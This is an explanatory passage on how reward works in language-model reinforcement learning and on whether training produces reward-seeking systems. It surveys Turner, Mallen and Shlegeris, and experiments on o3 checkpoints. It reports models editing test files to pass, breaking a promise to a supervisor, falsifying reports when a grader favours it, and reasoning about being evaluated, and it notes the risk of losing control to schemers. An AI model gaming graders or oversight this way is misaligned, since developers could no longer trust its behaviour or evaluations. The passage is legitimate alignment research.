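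*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses a different remedy, adding artificial rewards of 0 to a group of correct answers. With one such 0, each of the eight correct answers has an advantage of about +0.33. The added 0 changes the update even though the model wrote no answer that earned it and no grader issued it. More zeros make the advantages larger, but the paper reports that larger advantages do not improve performance.

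The same reward can also have very different effects in different groups. A correct answer has an advantage of about +2.65 if the other seven are wrong, but only +0.38 if six of the other seven are right. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the general pattern that training reinforces correct answers more strongly when they are rarer. Multiplying every score in a group by 100 or adding 1 to each does not change the advantages. The format reward therefore has no effect on a group in which every answer follows the format.

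Other algorithms turn the same scores into different numbers. *Save Your Saturated Data* uses the version of the standard deviation that divides by n − 1 instead of n. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the leave-one-out method from Ivison's lecture, the baseline for each answer is the average score of the others. For two correct answers out of eight, the results are:

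| Calculation | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, dividing by n | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| GRPO, dividing by n − 1 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Leave-one-out | +0.86 | −0.29 |

### The penalty for drift

Many training runs also penalise the model for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective is then to maximise

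E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their answers' probabilities, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and without a penalty the language model might come to give the same high-scoring answer every time.

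A common way to apply the penalty is to subtract β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) from the grader's score. For example, if β is 0.1 and training has made a correct answer 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model, the penalty is 0.1 × log 7.4, or about 0.2. If the grader gave the answer 1, training uses about 0.8. Because the penalty depends on the model's own probabilities, two models that write the same answer can get different totals, and a grader that sees only the prompt and the answer can't compute the penalty.

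DeepSeek kept the penalty for R1 as a separate term outside the reward, with β set to 0.001. Every 400 steps it replaced the reference model with the latest version, so the penalty limited how far the model moved from that version rather than from the one it started with. Ivison told his students in late 2025 that developers now often leave the penalty out.

### What "the reward" can refer to

The sentence "the model got a high reward" is therefore ambiguous. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation about the motives that training might produce, Alex Mallen distinguishes several quantities that a reward-seeking model might care about. One case he imagines is a bug that lets a model overwrite the reward used in *stochastic gradient descent*, the procedure that changes the weights, even though the tests fail and the log shows a low reward. In the multiplication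 example, the quantities are:

| Meaning of "the reward" | In the example | How it can differ from the others |
|---|---|---|
| The value used in the update | The number from which the training program computes the change to the weights | A bug can change it after grading |
| The logged value | The number in the training records | It can be 0 while the update uses 1 |
| The score the grader would assign | The checker's output if it ran on this answer | It is defined even if the checker never runs |
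| Doing well by the training criteria | Giving the correct product | "Four hundred and eight" is correct but can fail an exact match |

Mallen also distinguishes reward from return, the quantity that basic policy-gradient methods use to reinforce an action. The two are equal for every token when a single undiscounted reward comes at the end, as is standard for language models. They can differ if the grader also rewards intermediate steps.

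Once the developer releases a model, it usually stops receiving a reward signal. When somebody asks it for 17 × 24, the checker could still score the answer, but nobody runs it, and the model's weights stay the same. A developer can later use the conversation for training, and DeepSeek took some of its prompts from users who had agreed to this. The reward then goes to a model in training for a new answer to the old prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions online learning, in which a model would keep learning as it works, as a future paradigm. Mallen thinks developers might adopt such training, and that without it, a reward-seeking model might behave as if it were still in training.

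### Implicit reward

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They nevertheless subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The reason lies in the objective with the drift penalty. For any reward function r, the policy that maximises this objective is

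π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two scores. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the *implicit reward*. DPO substitutes it for a reward model's score in the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

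When training starts, the model is identical to its reference model, so every answer has an implicit reward of 0. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. Their implicit rewards are then about 0.07 and −0.07, and the predicted probability of the recorded preference is 0.53.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has a reward function but no reward signal. The training program compares probabilities for answers already in the dataset, rather than having the model write an answer and receive a score for it. The reward function also changes with every update, because it is computed from the model being trained.

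The term is useful when people use the function as a grader, for example to label new pairs of answers for another round of DPO. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that it fits the training data about as well as an ordinary reward model but is less accurate on new data, especially data of a different kind. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two types when trained from the same language models on the same data. The implicit ones relied more on the particular words in an answer and did worse on paraphrased or translated answers. They did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were absent from the training data.

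The term "implicit reward" is less useful for explaining what a model is trying to achieve. Razin and colleagues trained an implicit reward model to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It picked the valid route from a pair 99.3% of the time, but could not produce any valid route itself. A high implicit reward means only that an answer is more probable under the trained model than under the reference model. Any language model, however it was trained, has an implicit reward function relative to any reference model that can produce the same answers. By the formula above, every model is optimal for its own implicit reward, so saying that it maximises that reward adds nothing to a description of its behaviour.

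## Does training on a reward signal produce a system that seeks the signal?

Cohen's argument about advanced agents fails at its first assumption if training on reward doesn't produce an agent that pursues reward. Whether training does so depends partly on how the training algorithm uses each reward.

### Where reward enters the update

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the policy's weights θ to raise the expected return J(θ). Let τ be a complete run, with probability P(τ) under the current weights and return G(τ):

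J(θ) = Σ P(τ) G(τ)

The weights affect how likely each run is, but a given run has the same return whichever policy produced it. The gradient, which is the direction in which J rises fastest, is therefore

∇J = Σ G(τ) ∇P(τ) = Σ P(τ) G(τ) ∇log P(τ) = E[G(τ) ∇log P(τ)]

The middle step uses the identity ∇log P = ∇P / P to turn a sum over every possible run into an average, which the training program can estimate from a few actual runs.

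The probability of a run is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

P(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms depend on θ, so the environment's terms drop out of the gradient. After each run, the program makes this update, where α is the learning rate:

θ ← θ + α G(τ) Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

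Each ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is a change to the weights that makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ, and the return determines the size of the change. Ronald Williams published this algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992. Later methods such as GRPO replace the return with an estimated advantage and limit the size of each step.

Suppose the can robot makes one choice per run. It fetches the can with probability p, for a return of 0.81, or waits until the run ends, for a return of 0. A single weight θ sets p through the logistic function, so ∇log π is 1 − p for fetching and −p for waiting. If θ starts at 0 and α is 1, fetching the can raises θ by 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405, and p rises from 0.5 to 0.60. Waiting changes nothing, because its return is 0. The average change in θ per run is

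p(1 − p) × (return from fetching − return from waiting)

The training program uses the number 0.81 only to multiply the change to the weight, and can discard it after the update. The policy receives the state as its input, not the reward. The algorithm never differentiates the reward function, so it does not need the function's formula. A robot could therefore learn to fetch cans without any part of its network representing reward.

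A designer can also give the policy its past rewards as an input. Cohen's video-game agent would need this or similar information to work out what scores points, but policy-gradient training doesn't require the policy to receive it.

### Running right

The derivation shows that the training program's updates raise expected return on average, but not what the trained policy aims at. To find that out, we have to look at situations where reward occurs without the things that accompanied it in training, or where those things occur without reward.

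*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a video game agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where a policy is still competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designer rewarded.

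The reward function was correct, but during training, running to the end of the level always collected the coin too, so aiming for the end earned the same reward as aiming for the coin. The agent earned a high return while aiming at neither the coin nor the reward. This shows that training on reward doesn't necessarily produce a reward-seeking policy. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the game-playing network was small and had no information about its own training.

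Eric Drexler made an early version of the general point in section 18 of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He distinguished a reinforcement learning system from the agents it produces, and described reward as a signal that guides training rather than a source of value to the agent.

### Turner's argument

The best-known version is *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Suppose the can robot must choose between pressing a stuck key on the counter, which sends a 1 although no can has dropped, and putting a can in a bin whose counter is switched off. A reward optimiser presses the key. The definition depends only on the agent's choices, so an agent can satisfy it without explicitly representing reward.

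Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning won't produce agents that value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Turner also argues that designers should think of reward as a *reinforcement schedule*, which determines which of the agent's computations become stronger, rather than as a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. For example, rewarding an agent for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens the computations that lead it to recognise rubbish, move towards it and pick it up.

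Turner replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove its associations. Suppose a person presses a cognition-updater button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot later learns what the button does. If the robot pressed the button itself, it would only become more likely to press it again. Its training has strengthened computations about rubbish, which give it no reason to want that change. They may even give it a reason to stay away from the button, since a robot that came to care about pressing it would put away less rubbish. Turner thinks this is why most people don't seek direct stimulation of their brain's reward system. They have come to care about things such as their dogs, and the stimulation would make them care less about those things.

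The argument depends on what the robot was computing when the reward arrived. Turner accepts that someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be could strengthen that thought and become more interested in reward for its own sake. Likewise, a robot that hits the button by accident early in training becomes more likely to hit it again. He proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the effect of pressing it. He expects that by then the robot will have other aims that give it reason not to press.

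He doesn't deny that some people care about reward, and he expects advanced agents to have weaker, secondary values about it. In a footnote he guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, which by his own definition is choosing reward over the task.

The second claim is easier to accept as a claim about individual updates. For example, when every answer in a GRPO group is correct, the rewards are accurate but reinforce nothing. Over many runs, however, the policy-gradient formula pushes the policy towards higher expected return. A designer can use reward to rank policies, as Abel and Ho suggest, and still expect the trained policy to have some other aim.

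### Selection and convergence

One objection is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that animals try to maximise their *inclusive genetic fitness* (roughly, the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on), because evolution selected them for it.

Training that selects for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the environment. Training then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so an agent that seeks reward has no advantage over one that seeks red objects.

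The evolution analogy shows that selection doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues what it was selected for. It is weaker evidence about agents that understand the selection process while it is still shaping them, because for most of their history humans had no concept of a gene and couldn't have aimed at spreading their genes.

A related objection appeals to convergence theorems, which guarantee that some algorithms eventually find a policy that maximises return. *Value iteration*, for example, stores a value for every state and repeatedly updates each one from the values of the states it leads to. Suppose the stuck key gives the can robot a reward of 1 at every step while it is held down. With γ at 0.9, holding the key is worth 10, and the updates carry this value outwards to other states, multiplying it by 0.9 at each step. From 11 steps away, going to the key is worth about 3.14, while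 delivering a can every three steps forever is worth 0.81/(1 − 0.729), or about 2.99. Under the optimal policy, the robot therefore goes to the key from up to 11 steps away.

Real people don't have to cross the world to take cocaine, but the person in Turner's example does, because their learning algorithm has spread the drug's high value back to their current state. The theorems require the algorithm to take account of every state and action, and an agent that tried everything at least once in the real world would soon destroy itself. A policy-gradient robot that has never pressed the key has received no update in favour of pressing it. If it presses the key once in a million runs, the factor p(1 − p) makes the average update about a millionth of the difference in return.

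This counters the claim that training must produce a reward optimiser, but an agent may still find the key. In a simulated environment, agents explore much more than a person could, because developers can run millions of attempts and a fatal mistake does no lasting harm.

### Planning with predicted reward

Gwern Branwen and Steven Byrnes replied that agents which plan with a learned reward predictor do target reward. Such an agent predicts the reward for several courses of action and chooses the best. Its program explicitly searches for actions with high predicted reward, so reward does more than scale the training updates. DeepMind's MuZero, which mastered Go, chess and Atari games, plans with a learned model that predicts rewards and values.

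Even this agent seeks a high output from its predictor, which can generalise wrongly like any other network. Suppose the can robot has only ever received a 1 for a can in the bin. If the predictor has learned to recognise falling cans, it might predict 0 for a plan to press the stuck key, but it might predict 1 if it has learned to recognise what moves the counter. If it predicts 0, training corrects it once the robot has pressed the key, and the planner can choose the key on the next run. A policy-gradient robot would typically need many presses before pressing became likely. People may be an intermediate case if, as Byrnes thinks, they plan with a learned value function.

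In September 2023 Turner added a note saying that his essay addresses *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which learn a policy without a model to plan with. He had originally written that he had also considered some model-based designs and thought the key lessons applied generally. He made an exception for AIXI, the theoretical agent in Ring and Orseau's argument, which explicitly maximises reward, but he doubted that any system trained in practice would resemble it.

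A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a blog post about how reward-seeking might emerge, separates two questions that this dispute tends to merge: whether an agent plans ahead, and whether it treats the reward process as something its actions can change. All four combinations are possible:

| | Treats the reward process as changeable | Treats the reward process as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Works out how to take control of its reward | Works out how to exploit a flaw in the reward function |
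| Doesn't plan ahead | Tampers by accident, and each success makes tampering more likely | Exploits a flaw by accident, and each success makes exploiting it more likely |

A policy-gradient agent could therefore become a reward optimiser by Turner's definition without reasoning about reward, if it found the key by chance often enough.

### Agents that already know about reward

In 2022, Turner expected an agent to develop other goals before any interest in reward. He argued that training strengthens computations already present, and an agent trained from scratch has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. If the agent is rewarded for putting away rubbish in a blue room, he saw no more reason to expect it to think that this leads to reward than to think that it leads to blue walls.

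A language model is trained on a lot of text about reward before its reinforcement learning starts. Turner noted in his essay that he hadn't analysed this case. He later withdrew the argument from ignorance, because a pretrained model already has the concept of reward and training can strengthen the model's use of it. He now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Another reason is that models may have learned from their training text that clever AIs pursue reward, and may pursue it too because they consider themselves clever AIs.

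He still predicts that ordinary training won't turn a model into a reward optimiser without further encouragement. A model would count as a counterexample only if it chose the signal over the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations and tried to influence the signal itself. Its developers also must not have told it to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so. Exploiting a badly written test wouldn't count, because he regards specification gaming as a different phenomenon.

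This standard excludes much of what other researchers mean by reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that, across many environments, habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts on that reasoning. It may want reward as an end or as a means to something else. Such a model might never tamper with anything, and if its graders are reliable, it might behave as its developers hope.

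### The behavioural selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research return to the selection argument but draw a weaker conclusion. In their model, selection acts on *cognitive patterns*, which they define as computations within the AI that influence its actions (quoted in Betley, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, 2026). Turner's rubbish-grabbing routine is one example and a desire for reward is another. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it, and a motivation is *fit* if acting on it strengthens it in this way.

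Turner's point about red objects shows that many motivations are equally fit when they always lead to the same rewards. But graders make mistakes, and then different motivations can lead to different rewards. Suppose a model trains on 100 programming tasks. The tests are sound for 95 of them, but for the other five, only an incorrect program passes. A model skilled enough to solve every task passes 95 if it aims to write correct programs, for an average reward of 0.95, and all 100 if it aims to pass the tests, for an average reward of 1.

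Suppose a single model acts on each motivation in half of its attempts. By the formula for the can robot's choice, the weight that favours aiming at the tests rises by an average of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0125 per attempt. This increase is small, but it continues for as long as the difference in reward does, and better tests would remove that difference.

A model with other motivations can also score 100. It could care about correct programs and have a separate habit of matching the tests wherever they look faulty. Or it could have a long-term goal and pass tests because it expects high scores to help it survive training and pursue that goal later. Mallen and Shlegeris treat reward-seeking, collections of narrower motivations, and such long-term goals as competing hypotheses that can't be distinguished by fitness alone. Which motivations training produces also depends on which patterns the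 model starts with and which are easy to learn.

Developers add another layer of selection by trying many algorithms, datasets and model designs and keeping whatever scores best. If a method that produced reward-seekers scored higher than one that produced narrower habits, developers might adopt it without knowing why it worked. This reply to Turner doesn't depend on how policy gradients work, but it does require reward-seeking to raise the scores that developers compare.

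### Episode, action and deployment

In Redwood Research's essay on *fitness-seekers*, Mallen argues that a desire for reward isn't especially privileged among simple, highly fit motivations. Fitness-seekers are AIs that aim at reward or at something closely connected to the process that selects them. He distinguishes three such aims: reward on the episode, return on the action, and influence in deployment.

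Suppose a coding agent works on a task in three steps and gets a reward after each. At the third step, it finds a way to raise the recorded reward for the first. An agent that seeks *reward on the episode* gains by doing this, since the total goes up. If the training program judges each action only by the rewards that follow it, an agent that seeks *return on the action* gains nothing, because raising an earlier reward would not strengthen the current action.

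An agent that seeks *influence in deployment* wants to affect what the released model does. Suppose a developer trains several models, then discards any that show signs of cheating. Exploiting a faulty test might maximise an agent's reward but prevent its release. The influence-seeking agent would avoid the exploit, while the other two would use it. In ordinary training, where nobody can alter past rewards and developers release the highest-scoring model, all three might behave identically.

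Mallen thinks fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise. One reason is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable for that task. A model with the better motivation of following instructions can then exploit the faulty tests too, and earn as much reward as a fitness-seeker, or nearly as much.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares fitness-seekers with classic schemers, which behave well during training in order to gain power later. Different copies of a fitness-seeker generally don't share a goal. Each may, for example, care only about the reward for its own current actions. Many might also be satisfied at modest or trivial cost. The essay therefore argues that fitness-seekers are easier to defend against than classic schemers, though more likely to arise. It makes an exception for vastly superhuman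 fitness-seekers, which it predicts would pose an enormous risk of humans losing control.

### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

Turner noted in 2022 that training on a broad range of tasks might favour reward-seeking. Thinking about reward could help with both mazes and sonnets, whereas skill at either one helps only with that task. He added that such training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities themselves. *Physics of RL* treats the question mathematically.

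The post divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. Let p be the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, a the average reward when the model reasons this way, and b the average reward when it doesn't. The post calls b the *local skill*, because it comes from habits that may work only in one environment. The expected reward is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

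All three quantities change during training. If the model follows the gradient of expected reward, the log-odds of each one rise at these rates:

- **Reward-seeking, p:** k₁ × p(1 − p)(a − b)
- **Reward-seeking skill, a:** k₂ × p × a(1 − a)
- **Local skill, b:** k₃ × (1 − p) × b(1 − b)

The rate for p has the same form as the update for the can robot's choice. The constants k₂ and k₃ are the *learnabilities* of the two skills, and k₁ is the corresponding constant for the tendency to reason about reward. A skill improves faster when the model uses it more often. If p is 0.01, the model uses its reward-seeking skill in 1% of attempts and its local skill in the other 99%. Both skills can eventually reach a perfect score, so reward-seeking is never necessary.

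In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over a local skill in two ways. It can start with a higher average reward, if the local skill doesn't catch up too fast. Or it can start with the same average reward and improve fast enough to pull ahead, despite getting less practice.

When a model trains in many environments, progress in one can carry over to others. The post examines a case in which reward-seeking starts with an advantage and transfers well between environments, while local skills hardly transfer. The less likely the model is to reason about reward at the start, the more environments it takes for reward-seeking to win out over local skills. On a log-log plot, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line.

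A simplified calculation shows how such a line could arise. When p is small, it grows at a rate of about k₁p²(a − b), so 1/p falls at a steady rate of k₁(a − b). Suppose k₁ is 1, and reward-seeking has an average advantage of 0.2 for 500 units of time before the local skill catches up. 1/p can then fall by 0.2 × 500 = 100, so reward-seeking takes over only if p starts above about 1 in 100. With N identical environments and perfect transfer of reward-seeking, 1/p falls N times as fast, but the local skills still take 500 units to catch up because each has to develop separately.

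| Initial probability of reward-seeking | Environments needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

This result depends on the assumption about transfer. If local skills transferred just as well, they would also catch up N times as fast, and adding identical environments would make no difference. A commenter on the post points out that arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. The same could be true of following the user's instructions, which is useful in nearly every environment whose grader rewards doing what the user asked.

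The post also simulates up to 10,000 environments that differ from one another. Each is a point in an abstract space, with random starting skills and learnabilities and more transfer between nearby points. Greater diversity still favours reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking brings an advantage on average and transfers no worse than the direct skills. The number of environments needed isn't meaningful in itself, because the post rescales the distances between environments to keep that number manageable.

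*Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. It treats reward-seeking as a single quantity and sorts every attempt into one of two types. It also assumes that skills a model learns without thinking about reward don't help when it does think about reward. But a model that has learned to program could use that skill whether or not it is seeking reward, and the post acknowledges that allowing for this would make reward-seeking more likely to win. A commenter suggests also accounting for the extra reasoning about the grader, which would put reward-seeking at a disadvantage if, for example, training penalized long answers.

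Because the growth rate is k₁p²(a − b), the model's starting point matters a lot. Doubling a small p makes p grow four times as fast. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by the research group Geodesic, calls this kind of pattern "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the strategies a model happens to explore early can determine what it finally learns. Developers could therefore influence the outcome through the text and examples they use in training before reinforcement learning. In the simplified calculation, reducing the initial probability of reward-seeking tenfold has the same effect as training on a tenth as many environments.

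### Measuring the pressures of training

*Physics of RL* expresses doubt that existing training runs could test its model, because nobody could study the model's assumptions one at a time. It proposes small experiments instead. Researchers would choose tasks on which reasoning about reward helps, and fine-tune a language model to reason this way often enough for training to reinforce it. They would first train it on each task alone to measure how much each kind of skill transfers to the others. Then they would train it on several tasks at once and check whether reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting probability, as the paper's model predicts.

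Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, takes a more general approach by introducing *trait selection decomposition*, a formal framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers intend it as a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, and they verified it empirically across different training pipelines and models. If developers could measure which pressure makes an unwanted trait spread, they could change that part of the training instead of suppressing the trait afterwards.

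The framework predicts that more varied training, at a fixed amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This is because adding environments reduces the practice in each. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 updates, split evenly between environments. Going from 10 environments to 1,000 cuts the practice for a habit that works in only one of them from 1,000 updates to 10, while a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all 10,000. More varied training equally favours general strategies that developers want, such as checking one's work or doing what the user asked, so the prediction doesn't imply that reward-seeking will beat them. If reward-seeking and doing the task transfer equally well, the accuracy of the graders becomes more important, because each grading error gives reward-seeking an advantage.

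## What do experiments on language models show about reward-seeking?

As long as a grader rewards what the user wants, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that tries to help the user. An experimenter can tell them apart only in cases where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such cases by changing what models believed about their graders. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader can be a reward model in training, an automated test in an evaluation, or a monitor that watches a released model. The boat that circled through the same targets wasn't reward-seeking in this sense, because it had no concept of a grader. A model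 that wants the grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, is still reward-seeking. The definition also allows a model to seek reward in one context but not another, such as in programming but not in conversation.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest way to give a model a belief about its grader is to state it in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise the statement as a test and do what the tester seems to want. Højmark and colleagues therefore used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which is further training on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that describe a world where some claim is true. The documents described what graders reward but never showed an AI acting on that information, so the model had no examples of such behaviour to copy.

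In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, which made the results hard to interpret. One model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European Union law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model that reads about a grader's preference could likewise infer that users share it.

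The final version puts two parties in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half about each party. Both then write programs for the same tasks, and the measure is

gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy)

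If the rates are 90% and 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both the grader and the users would have a gap of about 0. When averaging over many tasks, the researchers use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of rates. The example above then gives ln 9 − ln 0.25, or about 3.6. Log-odds make it easier to compare a style that a model nearly always uses with one that it uses half the time.

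The researchers repeated the procedure with two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors or stops when one occurs. They also replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional EU law, which they expected to matter least to a model writing code.

### Models with known aims

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, every version favoured the party it was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by a gap of 81 points.

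On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. The original model already favoured the grader on these tasks, and the training to please users had worked least well there. The gaps still moved towards users after training, so a change in the gap is more informative than whether a single gap is positive or negative.

Two models trained by Redwood Research provided an independent check. Redwood had used reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the models could pass the tests by editing the test files, and both learned to do so. The gap for comprehensions, averaged over the grader's three opponents, rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model. Redwood had already noticed that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b.

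The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why the models also changed how they built lists. The result suggests this training made the models more responsive to graders in general. The evidence for Kimi K2.5 is weaker because its gaps on one set of tasks were either smaller than the original model's or negative, with large uncertainty.

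### The o3 checkpoints

The main experiment used four *checkpoints*, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run in the training of OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions of conflict.

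The grader's advantage over each of the other parties, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to whatever the documents described. The increase in the grader's advantage was clear on short Python tasks, but smaller and less certain on programming exercises in a more realistic setting.

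The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its task, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
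|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The copy given this belief usually kept its promise, even though its documents also claimed that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. A developer who saw only that this copy broke its promise 9% of the time might conclude that the model was honest, when its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

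The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty in general more salient to the model, regardless of which party they described as valuing it.

### Other explanations for the increase

Later checkpoints might have been better at learning from the documents. All four checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked directly, but the later ones brought up the documents more often while working on tasks. The researchers repeated the analysis of coding style using only answers whose written reasoning recalled a preference correctly, and the average gap still grew. But on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers met this condition.

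The models' reasoning also almost never mentioned what users, leadership or EU law wanted. An answer could pass the filter by recalling only the grader's preference, so many apparent choices of the grader over somebody else may have involved no comparison. Thinking of the grader first could be how reward-seeking works in practice, but graders may also just come to mind more easily during programming. Højmark and colleagues suggest putting the grader in conflict with Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely related to programming, but they have not run that test.

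The paper lists several other limits. The evidence for an increase comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. Fine-tuning might have changed more than the intended beliefs. The researchers also had to refine the documents and the training method extensively before the results became reliable. If a new model showed no gap, it might not be seeking reward, or the documents might not have worked.

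Stating the conflict in the prompt produced a different result. Both the early and the late checkpoint favoured the grader, but the gap did not consistently grow between them, and in some versions it was larger at the early checkpoint. GPT-5.5, a released model with safety training, was especially sensitive to wording. In one version it favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points against two opponents. Adding a short label that hinted at a hidden task changed these gaps to −9 and −5.

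Højmark and colleagues trust the documents more than the prompts because late checkpoints reason more about whether a prompt is a test. The late checkpoint also follows instructions less well in general, which would shrink its gaps. But they also trust the documents partly because the documents show the increase they expected, so that result can't also count as evidence that the increase is real. Both methods recovered a planted aim, so that doesn't settle which is better. The experiment with Redwood's models is better support, because someone else had trained those models and formed an opinion of them.

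### What models write about graders

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so one can read what they say about reward. OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) did this for the same o3 run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. *Metagaming* is their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario in the prompt. In one scenario about falsifying records, the model speculated that the scoring might check for certain keywords.

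During the run, metagaming increased on tests of both alignment and capability. On the alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model recognised that its alignment was being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run contained no alignment training. Metagaming also rose on a task where the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

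The next question is what safety training does to this reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the released o3 and found no single pattern:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Deliberately failing a test to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% |

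The rate of misaligned actions on the falsification test also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the released model had learned to be honest for the intended reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. Outside tests, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

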